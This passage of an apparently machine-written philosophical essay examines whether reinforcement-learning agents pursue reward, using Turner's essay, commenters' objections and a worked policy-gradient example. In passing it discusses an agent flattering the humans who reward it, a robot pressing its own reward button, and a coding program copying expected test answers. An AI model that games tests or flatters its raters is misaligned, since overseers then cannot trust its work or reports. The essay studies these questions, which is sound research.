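Abel and Ho can accept this. They count ease of computation among the properties of a notation, alongside its meaning, and remark that a plan to cook at home more is easier to start on than a plan to eat out less. Their view explains why two rewards can express the same goal, but predicting what a learner will do also requires knowing which of the two it received.

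### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) focuses on these effects on learning and makes two claims. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The second is that reward isn't a kind of utility, because a utility expresses how good an outcome is, whereas a reward changes the agent's neural network.

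For example, suppose a robot releases its parcel with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and otherwise waits, where θ is a number that training adjusts. In policy-gradient learning, the family of methods Turner has in mind, a release followed by a return of G changes θ by αG(1 − p), where α sets the speed of learning. Waiting followed by a return of G changes θ by −αGp. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a release with a return of 10 raises p to 0.62, while one with a return of 1 raises it only to 0.51. After training, the robot contains θ but need not contain any record of G or any representation of reward.

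Turner's argument that the agent won't pursue reward runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward affects an agent only through updates that make some actions more likely in some situations.
2. The updates build on what the agent is already doing. If someone rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, they strengthen its tendency to recognize and pick up rubbish, not thoughts about reward.
3. By the time the robot understands that it could press its own reward button, it already cares about rubbish.
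4. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay where it was. So the robot has a reason not to press it.

Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent tries everything, and that if they applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward, noting that evolution selected for genetic fitness and people mostly don't pursue it.

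In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that training favours whatever gets more reward. An agent that understands its situation will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, whenever the two differ. He argues that the agent would learn the task instead only if the reward matched it perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden adds that small mismatches may be everywhere. For example, when people give the rewards, an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what will please them. Christiano also reads Turner as arguing from the fact that people don't simply try to get a high reward. He thinks this is weak evidence, because human brains do much besides searching for behaviour that gets reward, and he finds the comparison with evolution a much stronger argument.

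Steve Byrnes, another researcher, would replace "won't" with "won't necessarily". Early in training, reward and success go together, so an agent might come to want success, reward or both. If it wants success and understands its situation, it may avoid the actions that would teach it to want reward. Training methods can also favour a policy that gets slightly less reward than another, for instance by penalizing complexity.

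Byrnes's version seems the most defensible. Turner's third premise depends on the order in which an agent learns things, and that order varies. A language model has usually read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote that this case still needed analysis. The argument also doesn't cover agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximizes reward.

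Suppose a program that should write software learns to copy the expected answers to the tests. It gets reward without doing the job, but this doesn't show that it is pursuing reward, because it may be pursuing passed tests instead. Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" suggests a better experiment, in which the agent must choose between doing the task and getting reward, and can't have both. Here the program should also have a third option, which is to pass the tests without doing the task or getting reward.

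The claim that reward isn't a kind of utility goes too far. In the example with θ, let G₁ be the return for releasing and G₂ the return for waiting. The average update is

αp(1 − p)(G₁ − G₂)

which is α times the slope of the expected return as θ changes. The training algorithm therefore climbs towards higher expected return, even if the robot has no such aim. A designer can choose the numbers because they represent the manager's preferences and then feed them to an algorithm that uses them to adjust θ. The same numbers do both jobs, though as the bird and the aisle show, the numbers that are best for one job may be poor at the other.

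### Is there a true number?

A constructivist about utility holds that the numbers are only a way of writing preferences down. The strongest argument for this view comes from the uniqueness clause of the vNM theorem. Our evidence about someone's utility is what they choose, and no choice between lotteries could show whether the top-row delivery really has a utility of 6 or 0.8. Choices determine only what all the permitted scales have in common. This view also explains why the theorem needs no assumptions about how anyone arrives at their choices.

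A realist answers that we can look inside the agent. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) examines what she calls a straightforward answer to where values are in thought: we decide using explicit representations of value, and these are our values. Research based on reinforcement learning suggests that people may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. If a scientist could find such a quantity, alter it and see choices change as predicted, it would be a cause of behaviour with a definite size. The constructivist's argument also considers only settled preferences. The three robots in the aisle would make the same choices between complete plans, but anyone who watched them learn could tell which robot had which reward.

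The realist is right that the numbers in a learner can be real causes of its behavior, but this doesn't make any of them its utility. Suppose all three robots explore enough to learn the aisle perfectly. Their stored values for moving right from the last square are 0, 10 and 20. If these numbers were utilities, the robot with 0 would not care about a delivery, and the robot with 20 would care twice as much as the robot with 10, yet all three behave identically. The difference between the values of moving right and moving left is 1.9 in all three robots. A realist can point to that difference inside each robot, and a constructivist can derive it, up to a choice of scale, from the robot's preferences.
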